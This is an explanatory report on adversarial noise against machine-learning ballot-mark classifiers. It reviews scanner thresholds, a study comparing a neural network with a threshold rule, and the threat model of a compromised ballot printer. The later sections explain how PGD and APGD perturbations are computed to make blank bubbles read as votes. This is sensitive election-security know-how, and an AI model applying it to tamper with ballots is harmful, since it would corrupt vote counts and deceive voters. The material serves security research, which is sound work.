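# Adversarial perturbations against machine-learning classifiers of ballot marks

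## How ballot scanners read marks, and the case for learned classifiers

Adversarial perturbations are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a machine-learning model misclassify it while a person sees nothing unusual. In elections, the inputs are the bubbles on a paper ballot, which are the printed ovals or boxes that voters fill in beside their choices. An optical scanner makes a digital image of the ballot, and a program called the mark classifier labels each bubble blank or marked. Most mark classifiers measure how dark the bubble is, but researchers have proposed replacing that measurement with a model trained on images of real ballots. If a scanner used such a model, someone who controlled ballot printing might add faint noise to blank bubbles so that the model counted them as votes.

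Most of the evidence on this attack comes from two studies. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of model to label images of bubbles, computed noise that caused misreadings, and then printed and scanned altered bubbles. A follow-up study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), tests six attacks on four models, also on printed paper, and adds a probabilistic model of how such an attack could affect an election. Both studies tested attacks on research models, not on voting systems used in any US jurisdiction. Mahmood and colleagues write that they chose their models to cover a range of designs, not to predict what a manufacturer would build.

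Paper ballots are the norm in the United States. Mahmood and colleagues cite figures from Verified Voting, an organization that tracks election equipment, showing that 69.2% of the country's tabulators, or vote-counting machines, are scanners. Another 25.9% are ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the voter's on-screen choices. The remaining 4.9% record votes without paper.

### From paper to vote

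IBM introduced its 805 Test Scoring Machine, which counted pencil marks, in 1937, according to *Document Analysis Issues in Reading Optical Scan Ballots* by Lopresti, Nagy and Barney Smith. Manufacturers later adapted the technology to ballots, and some ballot scanners still work in much the same way. Black rectangles called timing marks run along the edges of the page and show where each row of bubbles lies. As a row passes through the machine, a light sensor in each column measures the reflected light. A filled bubble reflects less light than a blank one.

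Other scanners capture the whole page. At 200 dots per inch, a US letter page becomes an image of 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. The paper speeds up and slows down as the machine pulls it through, so software first corrects the resulting stretch in the image. It then aligns the scan with a reference image of the same ballot, using shared printed features, and corrects the colors. The reference image shows where each bubble is, so the software can cut out a small picture of every bubble on the page. The mark classifier labels these pictures one at a time. Mahmood and colleagues assume that every step before classification works correctly.

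*Ballot Interpretation*, part of the technical documentation of the nonprofit manufacturer VotingWorks, describes how the company's software reads a ballot. The software converts the scanner's gray image to black and white, setting the threshold separately for each image so that tinted paper does not register as ink. It stops if it finds an unbroken black streak down the page, which probably means dirt in the scanner. It also rejects a ballot whose timing marks are too close together, which means the page was printed at less than full size. A square barcode in the corner identifies the precinct and ballot style, which the software uses to look up where every bubble should be. It then compares each bubble with a template of an empty one to separate the voter's ink from the printed outline, and computes a "mark score", the share of the bubble's area that the voter filled.

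Once every bubble has a label, the rules of each contest determine how the labels become votes. A contest is one question on the ballot, such as the race for governor, and its rules state how many choices a voter may mark. A voter who marks fewer has undervoted, whether by leaving the contest empty or by choosing only two people for a council with three open seats. A voter who marks more has overvoted, which cancels all of that voter's choices in the contest. Misreading one blank bubble as marked can therefore add a vote that nobody cast if the voter left the contest empty, or cancel the voter's real vote if they had already used every available choice.

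The scanner saves the result as a cast vote record, which Kim, Carlini and colleagues define in *Improved Support for Machine-Assisted Ballot-Level Audits* as a record of all the selections a voter made on a single ballot. Some ballots have marks that the machine cannot interpret, so election officials look at them and determine what the voter meant before the record becomes final. This is called adjudication, and in Colorado a bipartisan team of election judges does it.

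How a scanner handles a problem ballot depends on whether the voter is still present. Bickley (2026), in *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report*, describes both situations for the VotingWorks system. At a polling place, officials can set the scanner to hold an overvoted ballot and show the voter the problem, and the voter then chooses to cast the ballot anyway or take it back. The central scanner processes batches of ballots, often absentee ones. It pauses when it finds a problem that officials have configured it to detect, and the operator decides whether to count the ballot or remove it, with no explanation from the voter.

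### The darkness threshold

The usual way to decide whether a bubble is marked is to measure how dark it is. Barretto, Chown and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Accuracy of Ballot Scanners Using Supervised Learning*, set out the rule. For each bubble, the software computes the average shading *s* within the bubble's area. It then compares *s* with a preset threshold α. Some modern scanners add a lower threshold, β, which gives three outcomes:

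- If *s* ≥ α, the bubble counts as marked.
- If β ≤ *s* < α, the mark is ambiguous and the ballot goes to adjudication.
- If *s* < β, the bubble counts as blank.

The best-documented example is Dominion's ImageCast scanner. Parts of 28 states were using Dominion equipment in 2021. *Dual Threshold Technology (Marginal Marks)*, a Dominion product sheet archived in 2018, says the scanner counts the pixels in each mark and compares the count with two thresholds that officials can adjust. Barretto and colleagues report the defaults as α = 35% and β = 12%. If a bubble covers 1,000 pixels, the scanner counts a mark with 400 dark pixels as a vote, sends one with 200 to a person for review, and treats one with 100 as blank without anyone looking at it.

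These numbers are choices, and other manufacturers choose differently. In VotingWorks' *Reliably Detectable Marks*, the recommended threshold is 7%. An empty bubble typically scores below 1%, so there is still a gap between blank paper and the lightest mark that counts. At 7% the system accepts an X or a half-filled bubble. It ignores a light dot, a fold in the paper, or a short line across the corner of the bubble. By default it has no middle category, although officials can add one: the definite and marginal thresholds are both settings in the files that configure the scanners for each election, as VotingWorks' *Election Package* explains. A mark that fills a tenth of the bubble would thus count as a vote under the VotingWorks default and disappear under Dominion's. (The comparison is rough, because the two companies do not measure the filled area in exactly the same way.)

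No threshold suits every mark. If officials set it too low, the scanner picks up folds and stray pen strokes, and if they set it too high, it misses real votes. Marks near the threshold are also hard to read consistently. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a scanner model with a threshold of 25% darkness, accurate to within two percentage points. Two scanners of that model may read marks between 23% and 27% dark differently. Even a single scanner may read the same mark differently on a second pass if the mark falls almost exactly on its threshold, because random sensor noise decides the outcome.

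### Marks that a threshold misreads

Some voters make check marks or crosses instead of filling in the bubble, rest the pen in a bubble and move on, or fill in a bubble and then cross it out. A mark that leaves a bubble neither clearly blank nor properly filled is called a marginal mark. A person can usually work out what the voter meant from the shape of the mark and the rest of the contest, but the average shading of a bubble contains no information about shape.

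When Barretto and colleagues ran a threshold rule on real ballots, it made two kinds of error. Small or light marks often contained too few dark pixels to reach even the lower threshold, so the program read them as blank and did not refer them to anyone. Bubbles that voters had filled and then crossed out were darker than ordinary votes, and the program counted them as votes for the rejected candidate.

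Such marks can decide a very close election. In the 2008 race for the US Senate in Minnesota, Norm Coleman led Al Franken by 215 votes in the first count. After a recount and months of litigation, Franken won by 312 votes out of 2.9 million. Minnesota law requires officials to count a vote whenever they can determine the voter's intent, even if the voter ignored the instructions. Lopresti and colleagues collected images of 6,737 ballots that the two campaigns had challenged in the recount. They found half-filled bubbles, marks that ran far outside the oval, erasures, intended votes that looked like cancelled ones, and ink that had bled through from the other side of the page. Because the collection contains only challenged ballots, it is weak evidence of how common such marks are. Lopresti and colleagues think it highly likely that the vast majority of that year's ballots were easy to read,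 but they point out that an error rate below 0.01% could have changed the winner.

Human readers are not a perfect standard either. In *Systematic Measurement of Marginal Mark Types on Voting Ballots*, Bajcsy, Li-Baboud and Brady (2015) isolated 461 marks that looked like neither a clean vote nor an empty bubble from 800 ballot images from Humboldt County, California. They asked ten people to sort these marks into types, such as check, cross or lightly filled. They then removed the marks on which the assessors did not agree closely enough and those that most assessors considered properly filled, which left 168. Judging whether a mark is a vote is probably easier than naming its type, as the assessors had to do. Even so, anyone training a model on marginal marks has to decide whose labels to trust.

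Bajcsy and colleagues used the 168 marks to train programs to identify the type of a mark, mainly to help test scanners. In another early study, in 2009, Xiu and colleagues trained a classifier on a few hundred ballots and reported strong results. Neither study used a large set of real ballots to compare a trained model with the rule that scanners use. Barretto and colleagues set out to make that comparison.

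### A trained network against a threshold

Their main dataset contained 23,846 scanned pages with 149,394 bubbles from the November 2009 election in Humboldt County. The researchers labeled every bubble by hand for both the type of mark and the voter's apparent intent, then compared their totals with the official count. The largest difference in any fully labeled contest was 15 votes out of 6,529. About 101,000 bubbles were blank and 42,165 were properly filled. Another 3,916 held marginal marks, or 8.5% of all marks. The most common marginal marks were light marks (1,903), followed by crosses (1,115), partly filled bubbles (489), marks the voter had crossed out (316) and check marks (93).

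The model was a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognize small visual patterns, such as a diagonal stroke, and combines them to classify a whole image. It was tiny by modern standards, with one convolutional layer of 25 pattern detectors followed by two further layers. It took a 28-by-28-pixel image of a bubble and output a probability for each of seven labels. The researchers had started with more layers, but the larger networks fitted the training images too closely and did worse on new ones.

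The researchers also needed a way to refer difficult cases to people. For each contest, they multiplied the probabilities of the labels that the network had assigned to the bubbles. If the product was below 0.95, the whole contest went to adjudication. So did any contest in which the network found three or more types of mark, since a voter who used several styles in one contest may have been correcting a mistake.

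Barretto and colleagues could not obtain a threshold scanner for comparison, so they wrote their own version. They modeled it on the Dominion system as patents and court documents describe it, with the default thresholds of 35% and 12%. This let them test the network and the simulated scanner on the same images of bubbles. But they acknowledge that a real scanner may measure a different area around each bubble and would sometimes give different results.

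The test set contained 68,612 Humboldt bubbles from page types that the network had not seen in training. The threshold program made 72 errors and the network made 24. This raised accuracy from 99.895% to 99.965%, a small gain that could matter in a close election. The network also sent fewer bubbles to adjudication, 2.135% against 3.179%.

Barretto and colleagues counted every bubble that went to adjudication as correct, assuming that officials would judge it correctly. Their breakdown of the results shows how much the accuracy figures depend on this generous assumption.

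| | Threshold correct | Threshold sent to adjudication | Threshold wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network correct** | 65,355 | 1,742 | 26 |
| **Network sent to adjudication** | 1,004 | 430 | 31 |
| **Network wrong** | 0 | 9 | 15 |

The network correctly read 26 of the 72 bubbles that the threshold program had misread, repeated the error on 15, and sent the other 31 to adjudication. More than half of the errors it avoided were thus avoided by referring the bubble to a person, who must still read it correctly for the result to improve. The network also made 9 errors on bubbles that the threshold program had referred to people. But it made no errors on bubbles that the threshold program had read correctly, and it left officials with about a third less work.

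Most of the network's own mistakes involved images with off-center bubbles, or crosses that it labeled as empty. Barretto and colleagues blame the off-center bubbles on their rather basic cropping method. The Humboldt ballots had no timing marks, so the software located each bubble by its distance from the corner of a printed border.

Better threshold settings would not have closed the gap between the threshold program and the network, at least on these ballots. The researchers searched for the best thresholds using the correct answers for these ballots. When they required the program to refer fewer bubbles than the network did, its best accuracy was 99.862%, worse than with the default settings. When they required it to be more accurate than the network, it had to send 97% of contests to adjudication. They also tried two ways of combining the network with the threshold rule, and neither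 was clearly better than the network alone.

A second dataset allowed a comparison with a real scanner. Pueblo County, Colorado, had released images of its ballots from November 2020 together with the official reading of each bubble, after any adjudication. Barretto and colleagues retrained the network on part of a sample of 1,719 ballots and tested it on the rest, about 35,000 bubbles. The network agreed with the official reading every time, excluding 161 bubbles that the software had failed to cut out properly and 36 contests with overvotes. But the test was easy. The Pueblo ballots contained very few marginal marks, possibly because the county had removed unusual ballots to protect voters' privacy, and the researchers' own threshold program made almost no mistakes on them either. The result suggests that a network would do no harm where scanners already work well, but it doesn't show that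 a network would beat a real scanner on messy ballots, a comparison the researchers list as future work.

The researchers' network was fast enough to keep up with ballot scanners. A fast central scanner handles around 300 ballots a minute, which they translate into at most 1,280 bubbles a second, and the network labeled all 68,612 test bubbles in less than a second on an ordinary laptop. They suggest that a manufacturer could train a model once for its own bubble style and scanning hardware, then deliver it as a software update. Reducing hand adjudication could save considerable work, because adjudicating an absentee ballot by hand can mean examining it in front of observers, copying the voter's choices onto a fresh ballot and scanning that one.

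### Adversarial examples

All of these ballots came from voters who were trying to be understood, and Barretto and colleagues did not test their network on bubbles designed to be misread. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it while a person does not. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013 in networks that identified objects in photographs, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to produce it. In their best-known illustration, a network that correctly recognizes a photograph of a panda labels it a gibbon after the researchers add noise too faint to notice. This can happen because a trained model combines thousands of pixel values and gives each its own weight, so many tiny changes add up if they all push the answer in the same direction. On a ballot, the equivalent attack would make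 a model label a blank bubble "marked". A threshold on average shading is harder to fool this way because it weights every pixel in the bubble equally, so the only way to raise the score is to make the bubble darker.

### Whether certified US scanners use trained classifiers

The attack matters in practice only if a scanner reads marks with a trained model. No public document considered here identifies a certified US tabulator that does this. There is fairly good evidence that some manufacturers' tabulators do not, and the question is open for others.

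The clearest case is VotingWorks, which announced in September 2026 that its system had become the first open-source one to earn federal certification (VotingWorks, 2026). The system is certified to version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), the current federal requirements for voting equipment. *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2026) records that an accredited laboratory, SLI Compliance, tested the system and reviewed its source code between December 2024 and June 2026, and that federal officials accepted the laboratory's report in August. Mississippi and New Hampshire had VotingWorks machines in 2026, according to *Election integrity requires free software* (Kooyman, 2026). The company's documentation describes the template comparison and the 7% threshold, and it mentions no trained classifier for reading marks. Documentation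 is weaker evidence than the source code, but the code is public, so outsiders can check the documentation against it.

Election Systems & Software, another large manufacturer, states in its *FAQs* that it uses no artificial intelligence in its voting systems, and it counts machine learning as artificial intelligence. This is the company's claim about its own products, but it is specific and would be embarrassing to get wrong. The evidence for Dominion is older. Its product sheet from 2018 describes a pixel count with two thresholds, but later versions of the software may work differently.

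Hart InterCivic (2025) reports that its Verity Vanguard became the first system certified to VVSG 2.0 on July 7, 2025. Certification alone does not show how a system reads marks, and it remains unclear whether Vanguard uses a darkness threshold, a trained model or another method. The same is true of the systems made by Clear Ballot and Unisyn, two smaller manufacturers.

These certifications also postdate the statement in *Busting the Paper Ballot* that no manufacturer had yet been certified to VVSG 2.0 and that details of the classification methods were therefore not available. Mahmood and colleagues expected this to change, because they read requirement 1.1.6-G as obliging vendors to publish how their systems classify a bubble. The test for that requirement is narrower. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a system must be able to report the mark detection thresholds it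 used, and election officials must be able to obtain this report at any time. Giving officials a report of thresholds does not amount to publishing a trained model, so an attacker could not count on certification to reveal one.

India Education Diary's *Rice University* reports that the National Science Foundation has awarded a grant to computer scientists at Rice, Texas A&M and the University of Alabama at Birmingham, who plan to train a ballot reader called Bubble Aid on data from millions of real ballots. They expect it to recognize hand-marked bubbles better than existing systems do. Mahmood and colleagues think researchers should look for weaknesses in learned classifiers before a manufacturer adopts one, because election equipment stays in use for many years, and so would a vulnerable classifier installed in it.

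## The assumed attacker: altered blank ballots from a compromised printer

Both studies assume an attacker who can change what a printer puts on blank ballots and who knows exactly how the scanner's mark classifier works. The attacker picks a candidate and adds noise to the bubble beside that candidate's name, faint enough that the bubble still looks empty to anyone who handles the ballot. Once the ballots have gone out to polling places, the attacker can do nothing more. The attack succeeds if the chosen candidate gets more counted votes than any rival.

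Mahmood and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers with ballots during production, in a warehouse or in transit. Changing the print file alters every ballot printed from it, while an attacker who reaches the ballots only after printing would probably have to print replacements and swap them in. In either case, the attacker can use one altered bubble many times, because the blank bubbles on a ballot are all supposed to look the same.

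### Why a printer can add votes but not erase marks

The ballots are printed before anyone votes, so the attacker can alter only blank bubbles. The attacker therefore tries to make a blank bubble read as marked, which is the Over attack. The Under attack, which makes a marked bubble read as blank, would require adding noise to a mark the voter has not made yet, and the voter's ink would cover any noise already printed there.

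Both studies still test Under attacks on digital images, and *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* also includes altered pictures of filled bubbles in its printed tests. Those results are informative about the models, but an attacker who controlled only the printing could not use them.

The attacker also cannot know who will receive which ballot. Suppose that Adams and Baker are running for one seat, and the attacker has altered the bubble beside Adams's name. If the classifier reads that bubble as marked, the result depends on what the voter does:

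- The voter skips the contest. The scanner counts a vote for Adams that nobody cast.
- The voter fills in the bubble for Adams. The ink covers the noise, and Adams gets a vote that was coming anyway.
- The voter fills in the bubble for Baker. The scanner finds two marks where the rules allow one, and reports an overvote.

Mahmood and colleagues cite an audit of the 2022 election in Leon County, Florida, which found that 19% of voters left at least one contest blank. They consider a presidential race an unlikely target because almost everyone votes in it. Local and state legislative contests further down the ballot are more exposed. A voter who skips one of them might not get the usual warning, because a scanner set to flag empty contests would not flag one that the classifier reads as containing a vote.

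The overvote is riskier for the attacker because it can draw attention. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0* (2021) requires polling-place scanners to have a function that stops on an overvote and lets the voter correct the ballot, but election officials decide whether to turn it on. If it is on, Baker's supporter sees a message saying there are too many marks, although the ballot shows only one. They can cast the ballot anyway, which cancels their vote in that contest, or ask for a new one, which may carry the same noise.

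Mahmood and colleagues write that, in their experience, voters often resubmit a rejected ballot. This is an impression from people who work with elections, and neither study tested how voters react when a scanner rejects a ballot that looks correct. Mahmood and colleagues also point out that an attacker has a reason not to make every altered bubble succeed, because poll workers would probably become suspicious if many voters had to ask for several new ballots. The main calculation in the 2026 study does not depend on how voters react, because it assumes that every vote for Baker on an altered ballot is lost. The study describes this as the worst case for a legitimate election.

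The attack would work differently on postal ballots, because the voter is not present to respond to the scanner's warning. Officials who examined the paper would find one filled bubble and one that looked empty, and could count the vote for Baker. Mahmood and colleagues analyze only in-person voting.

### Whether the attacker would know the classifier

Both studies use white-box attacks, which require knowing the model's architecture and its trained weights, the numbers it learned from example images. Mahmood and colleagues call this realistic because of their broad reading of requirement 1.1.6-G in VVSG 2.0. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* goes further and argues that openness and trust in elections make this knowledge necessary. It cites the guidelines' statement that "Manufacturers must not make their specifications proprietary."

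The requirement concerns reports of mark detection thresholds and offers less support than either study suggests. In the EAC's text, the sentence about proprietary specifications comes from the accompanying discussion, and its second half explains that auditors must be able to understand what counts as a valid mark on a particular scanner. The EAC's marked-up draft refers more broadly to "published manufacturer specifications", but these are also specifications for detecting marks.

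The next requirement in the guidelines is an example of such a specification. Every system must detect a pencil line 1 mm thick that runs through the center of the bubble along its long axis and is as dark as a No. 2 pencil can practically make it. An official can draw that line and check whether the scanner counts it. Neither requirement obliges a manufacturer to release a model's weights.

Describing a darkness-threshold method reveals almost as much as publishing the classifier. Anyone who knew the two threshold settings could build a fair copy of the pixel count that Dominion Voting describes. But a description of a trained model leaves out the trained numbers, which are nearly everything an attacker needs. The smallest model in the two studies, a linear support vector machine, has 2,001 of them, and the largest has almost 57 million. A linear support vector machine multiplies each pixel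 value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff.

An attacker who knew the architecture would still not know those numbers, because they depend on the training. They also affect how well an attack works. Mahmood and colleagues trained each architecture on two different sets of images, and the two versions often differed greatly in how much noise they could withstand.

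It is also unclear how a trained classifier would meet requirement 1.1.6-G. Such a model usually outputs a probability, so the reported threshold might be a figure such as 0.95. A manufacturer could apparently pass the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's test by reporting that number, but auditors would not learn which pen strokes reach it.

Under the stricter standard in a NIST paper on an earlier draft of the guidelines, a vendor must specify which marks its system reliably detects and which are marginal, and a system whose vendor cannot do so is counting votes with a "mystery algorithm" and is not certifiable. If federal officials applied that standard today, a manufacturer would have to explain in some detail how its model behaves, but might not have to disclose the weights.

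The requirement also applies to few systems so far. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), a list dated January 7, contains 88 systems, counting each version separately. Two met VVSG 2.0: Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 and Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1, whose certification the EAC's *Smartmatic VSR1 2.1 Certification and Scope of Conformance* (2025) dates to November 26, 2025. The other 86 hold certificates under standards from 2002 and 2005. The EAC certified VotingWorks' VxSuite 4.0 to VVSG 2.0 later in 2026.

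Virginia has since approved Vanguard, according to Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard®*. Hart is also working on a successor, version 1.1, which the EAC has accepted for testing (*Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Application Approval Letter*, 2025). But state participation in the federal program is voluntary, and older systems can keep their existing certificates without meeting the newer requirement.

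The white-box assumption is most plausible for a manufacturer that publishes its software. VotingWorks publishes its source code, and if it ever adopted a trained classifier and also released the weights, an attacker could download them. Researchers could also download them to look for weaknesses, which is the main argument for publishing them.

To get the weights of a closed system, the attacker would have to steal them from the manufacturer or extract them from a scanner, which would mean a second break-in besides the one at the printer. Black-box attacks don't need the weights, but neither study tried one on ballots, so both studies' results describe an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. An attacker with less knowledge would probably do worse, though nobody has measured how much worse on bubbles.

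### Whether the attacker could reach the ballots

Election officials design a ballot, send the layout to be printed, and distribute the finished ballots to voters. Mahmood and colleagues describe ballot printers as specialized vendors with long-term relationships with municipalities. They believe that an outsider is more likely to break into such a company than an insider is to tamper with ballots on purpose. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* suggests that a break-in is feasible because ballot printers are traditionally small vendors without robust cybersecurity teams, whereas the makers of election equipment count as critical infrastructure.

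These views are compatible, since a company that depends on repeat orders from election offices has a lot to lose by cheating but may still have poor defenses against someone else. Neither study supports them with a survey of printers or a record of past breaches. They are informed opinions, because researchers at the University of Connecticut's Voting Technology Center took part in both studies and the Connecticut Secretary of the State's office helped fund the 2025 one. The case for the attack still depends on these opinions about as much as on the machine learning.

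Detecting the attack would depend largely on how a particular election office works with its printer. Officials who approve a proof by eye check names, order and layout, and the attacker has designed the noise to escape that kind of inspection. A compromised printer could also send a clean proof and alter only the ballots printed afterwards. Seals and delivery records could help against someone who swaps boxes in a warehouse, but not against noise already in the print file.

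The attacker's reach also depends on how many companies print the ballots. Compromising one commercial printer that supplied a whole legislative district would affect far more ballots than compromising one that supplied a single town. Municipalities also print some ballots themselves when they run out. An attacker would have to compromise those office printers separately or accept that some ballots would be unaltered.

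### An attack without code on the scanner

Research on cheating with ballot scanners usually starts with the scanner's software. *Ten ways to make voting machines cheat with plausible deniability*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that we must presume any voting machine might be under an attacker's complete control at any time. One of its examples is a hacked scanner that interprets ambiguous marks in favor of one party whenever it can. Anyone who noticed might mistake the result for ordinary inaccuracy.

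In a more elaborate example from 2019, *UnclearBallot*, Bernhard, Kandula and colleagues wrote a malicious Windows scanner driver, the program that passes images from a scanner to a computer. They tested it with a Fujitsu scanner federally certified as part of Clear Ballot's voting system. The driver found the bubble the voter had filled and swapped its pixels with those of an empty bubble beside another candidate. The moved mark kept the voter's own style of filling, and the election software received a convincing image of a vote for someone else.

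Bernhard and colleagues then ran the method on 181,541 ballot images from the November 2018 election in Clackamas County, Oregon, targeting a ballot measure that had passed by 5%. They set the program to move only marks it could move cleanly. It altered 62,400 images, or 34%, and skipped the rest, including 20,117 on which it could not find the contest. Two of the researchers inspected a random sample of 1,000 altered images and saw no sign of manipulation. The program took an average of 279 milliseconds per ballot, less than the 352 milliseconds that Hart's fastest central scanner needed to scan one.

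The driver attack is more powerful in most respects. The driver acts after the voter has finished, so it can move a vote from one candidate to another, and it can keep a running count and stop once the result has changed. It also works against a plain darkness threshold, because the altered image shows a dark bubble in the wrong place. The printed noise can only add votes or cause overvotes, and it works only if the scanner uses a model that the noise can fool.

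The print attack does not require malicious code on election equipment. It leaves the scanner and its software unchanged, so an inspector comparing the installed program with the certified version would find that they match.

The two attacks also leave different evidence. UnclearBallot leaves the paper intact and falsifies the image, so a person who reviews only images sees the altered vote. Bernhard and colleagues built it to show that audits must examine the paper. After the print attack, the image matches the paper, and a person who looks at either should see an empty bubble where the machine counted a vote.

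## How the perturbation is computed

To compute the noise, an attacker starts from an image of a clean blank bubble and searches for a similar image that the mark classifier gets wrong. Both ballot studies write this search as an optimization problem:

maximize L(x′, y; θ) subject to ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the altered one, which the studies write as x_adv. The correct label, y, is "blank" in an Over attack, and θ stands for the model's trained weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The condition on the right requires the difference between the two images, measured by the p-norm, to stay within the perturbation budget ε.

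Developers train the model by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, while the images stay fixed. The attacker instead adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, without changing the weights.

The most common loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If a model assigns a blank bubble a 99% probability of being blank, the loss is 0.01. If noise cuts that probability to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6.

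Each image in the two studies is 40 by 50 pixels, or 2,000 gray values. Scanners store a gray value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 16/255 lets each pixel change by up to 16 gray levels. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, because 0 is already pure black and 1 is pure white.

### Following the gradient

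The attacker uses the input gradient to decide how to alter the image, because 2,000 pixels can change in far too many combinations to try at random. The gradient is a list of 2,000 numbers, one for each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly lighter. A negative number means that darkening the pixel would raise the loss. Software computes the list by backpropagation, which works backwards through the model from the output to the image. The calculation uses the weights of every layer, so the attacker needs white-box access.

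The fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow et al., 2014) uses the gradient only once, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so a direction that raises the loss at the start may not do so for the whole step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared the single step with a version that takes many small ones, using a network that recognizes handwritten digits. When the goal was to produce a wrong label chosen at random, the single step succeeded on 42% of images and the repeated version on all of them.

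Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to take repeated steps. With the l∞ norm, which limits the change at each pixel separately, it works like this:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed distance, lighter or darker according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. Do the same for any value below 0 or above 1.
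5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

With the l2 norm, which limits the overall length of the change, the projection in step 4 shrinks the whole noise pattern in proportion until it fits the budget.

PGD can fail even when an adversarial example exists. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes. Both matter for ballots, but the loss turned out to matter more than the step size.

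To solve the first problem, they proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), the main attack in both ballot studies. It starts with large steps to explore the range of permitted images, then shortens them. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if too few recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far. Each step also carries over part of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

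APGD improves only modestly on well-tuned PGD. Croce and Hein compared the two on 43 models trained to resist l∞ attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of the models. Its average robust accuracy was 54.00%, against 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best. In practice, APGD's advantage is that users don't have to find a good step size for each new model. APGD is still current, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks for testing models.

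### A worked example

The linear support vector machine, the simplest model in the ballot studies, shows why faint noise can be enough to change how a mark is classified. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from either study.

Suppose a bubble's score is the weighted sum of its pixel values plus a constant, and a score above zero means "marked". Of the 2,000 weights, half are 0.02 and half are −0.02, and a clean blank bubble scores −1.

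The attacker wants to raise the score. Darkening a pixel does this if its weight is negative, and lightening it does this if its weight is positive. But blank paper is already white and cannot get any whiter, so only the 1,000 pixels with negative weights are of use. (This ignores the printed outline of the bubble.) With a budget of 16/255, darkening all of them as far as allowed changes the score by

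1,000 × 0.02 × 16/255 ≈ 1.25

The score rises from −1 to about 0.25, and the label changes from "blank" to "marked". No pixel changes by more than 6.3% of the range from black to white.

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, and ignore the limit at white so that the noise can use all 2,000 pixels. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

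√2,000 × 0.02 × 16/255 ≈ 0.06

The attacker's noise is about 20 times as effective as random noise because every change pushes the score in the same direction. This advantage grows with the number of pixels, since the total effect of the attacker's changes is proportional to that number, while the total effect of random changes is proportional only to its square root.

On a scanner that measures average shading, the attacker's noise would raise the reading by only about three percentage points, too little to bring a blank bubble up to Dominion's default lower threshold of 12%.

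For a linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so one step in the right direction is the best possible attack. The repeated steps of PGD and APGD are needed for neural networks, whose gradients change as the image is perturbed.

### What the budget permits

The budget is defined only relative to a norm, which the attacker chooses. The table lists the size of the same noise under four norms, where the noise is a change of 16/255 at every pixel of a 40-by-50 image. The last column gives the budgets that *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* uses in its main tests, after a panel of election security experts judged which changes were too faint to notice.

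| Norm | What it measures | Size of a 16/255 change at every pixel | Budget in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Largest change at any pixel | 0.063 | 0.063 (16/255) |
| l2 | Square root of the summed squares | 2.8 | 2 |
| l1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 125 | 20 |
| l0 | Number of pixels changed | 2,000 | 1 |

An l∞ budget sets the same limit for every pixel and allows all of them to reach it. The l2 and l1 budgets limit the combined change across all pixels, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few. An l2 budget of 2 allows the attacker to turn four white pixels black (the square root of 4 is 2), change about 1,000 pixels by 16 gray levels each, or change all 2,000 by about 11. An l1 budget of 20 allows the attacker to turn 20 white pixels black, change about 320 pixels by 16 levels each, or change every pixel by about two and a half.

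The noise in the worked example, 1,000 pixels darkened by 16/255, has an l2 length of 1.98, just within the l2 budget. Its l1 length is 63, three times the l1 budget of 20. With equal weights of 0.02, that l1 budget can raise the score by only 0.4 however the attacker spreads it, and the model still classifies the bubble as blank. Real models do not weight every pixel equally. If the 20 most influential pixels had weights of 0.06, turning just those black would raise the score by 1.2 and flip the label. An l1 attack therefore works best on a model that depends heavily on a few pixels, while an l∞ attack can exploit many small weights at once.

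The l0 norm counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. The 2026 study tests three l0 attacks. The first can change a chosen number of pixels by any amount. The second can change up to 20 pixels and limits how much each one changes. The third ties the size of each change to how much the surrounding pixels vary, since an altered pixel stands out most in a plain area.

Mahmood and colleagues used only the l∞ norm and recommended that later work try others. The 2026 study tried other norms because a model that resists one kind of noise may not resist another, and nobody knew which kind would best survive printing.

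None of these norms measures visibility directly. Twenty black specks and a faint gray haze can have the same l1 norm but look very different. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric perfectly matches human perception, so researchers have to judge by eye which budgets are small enough.

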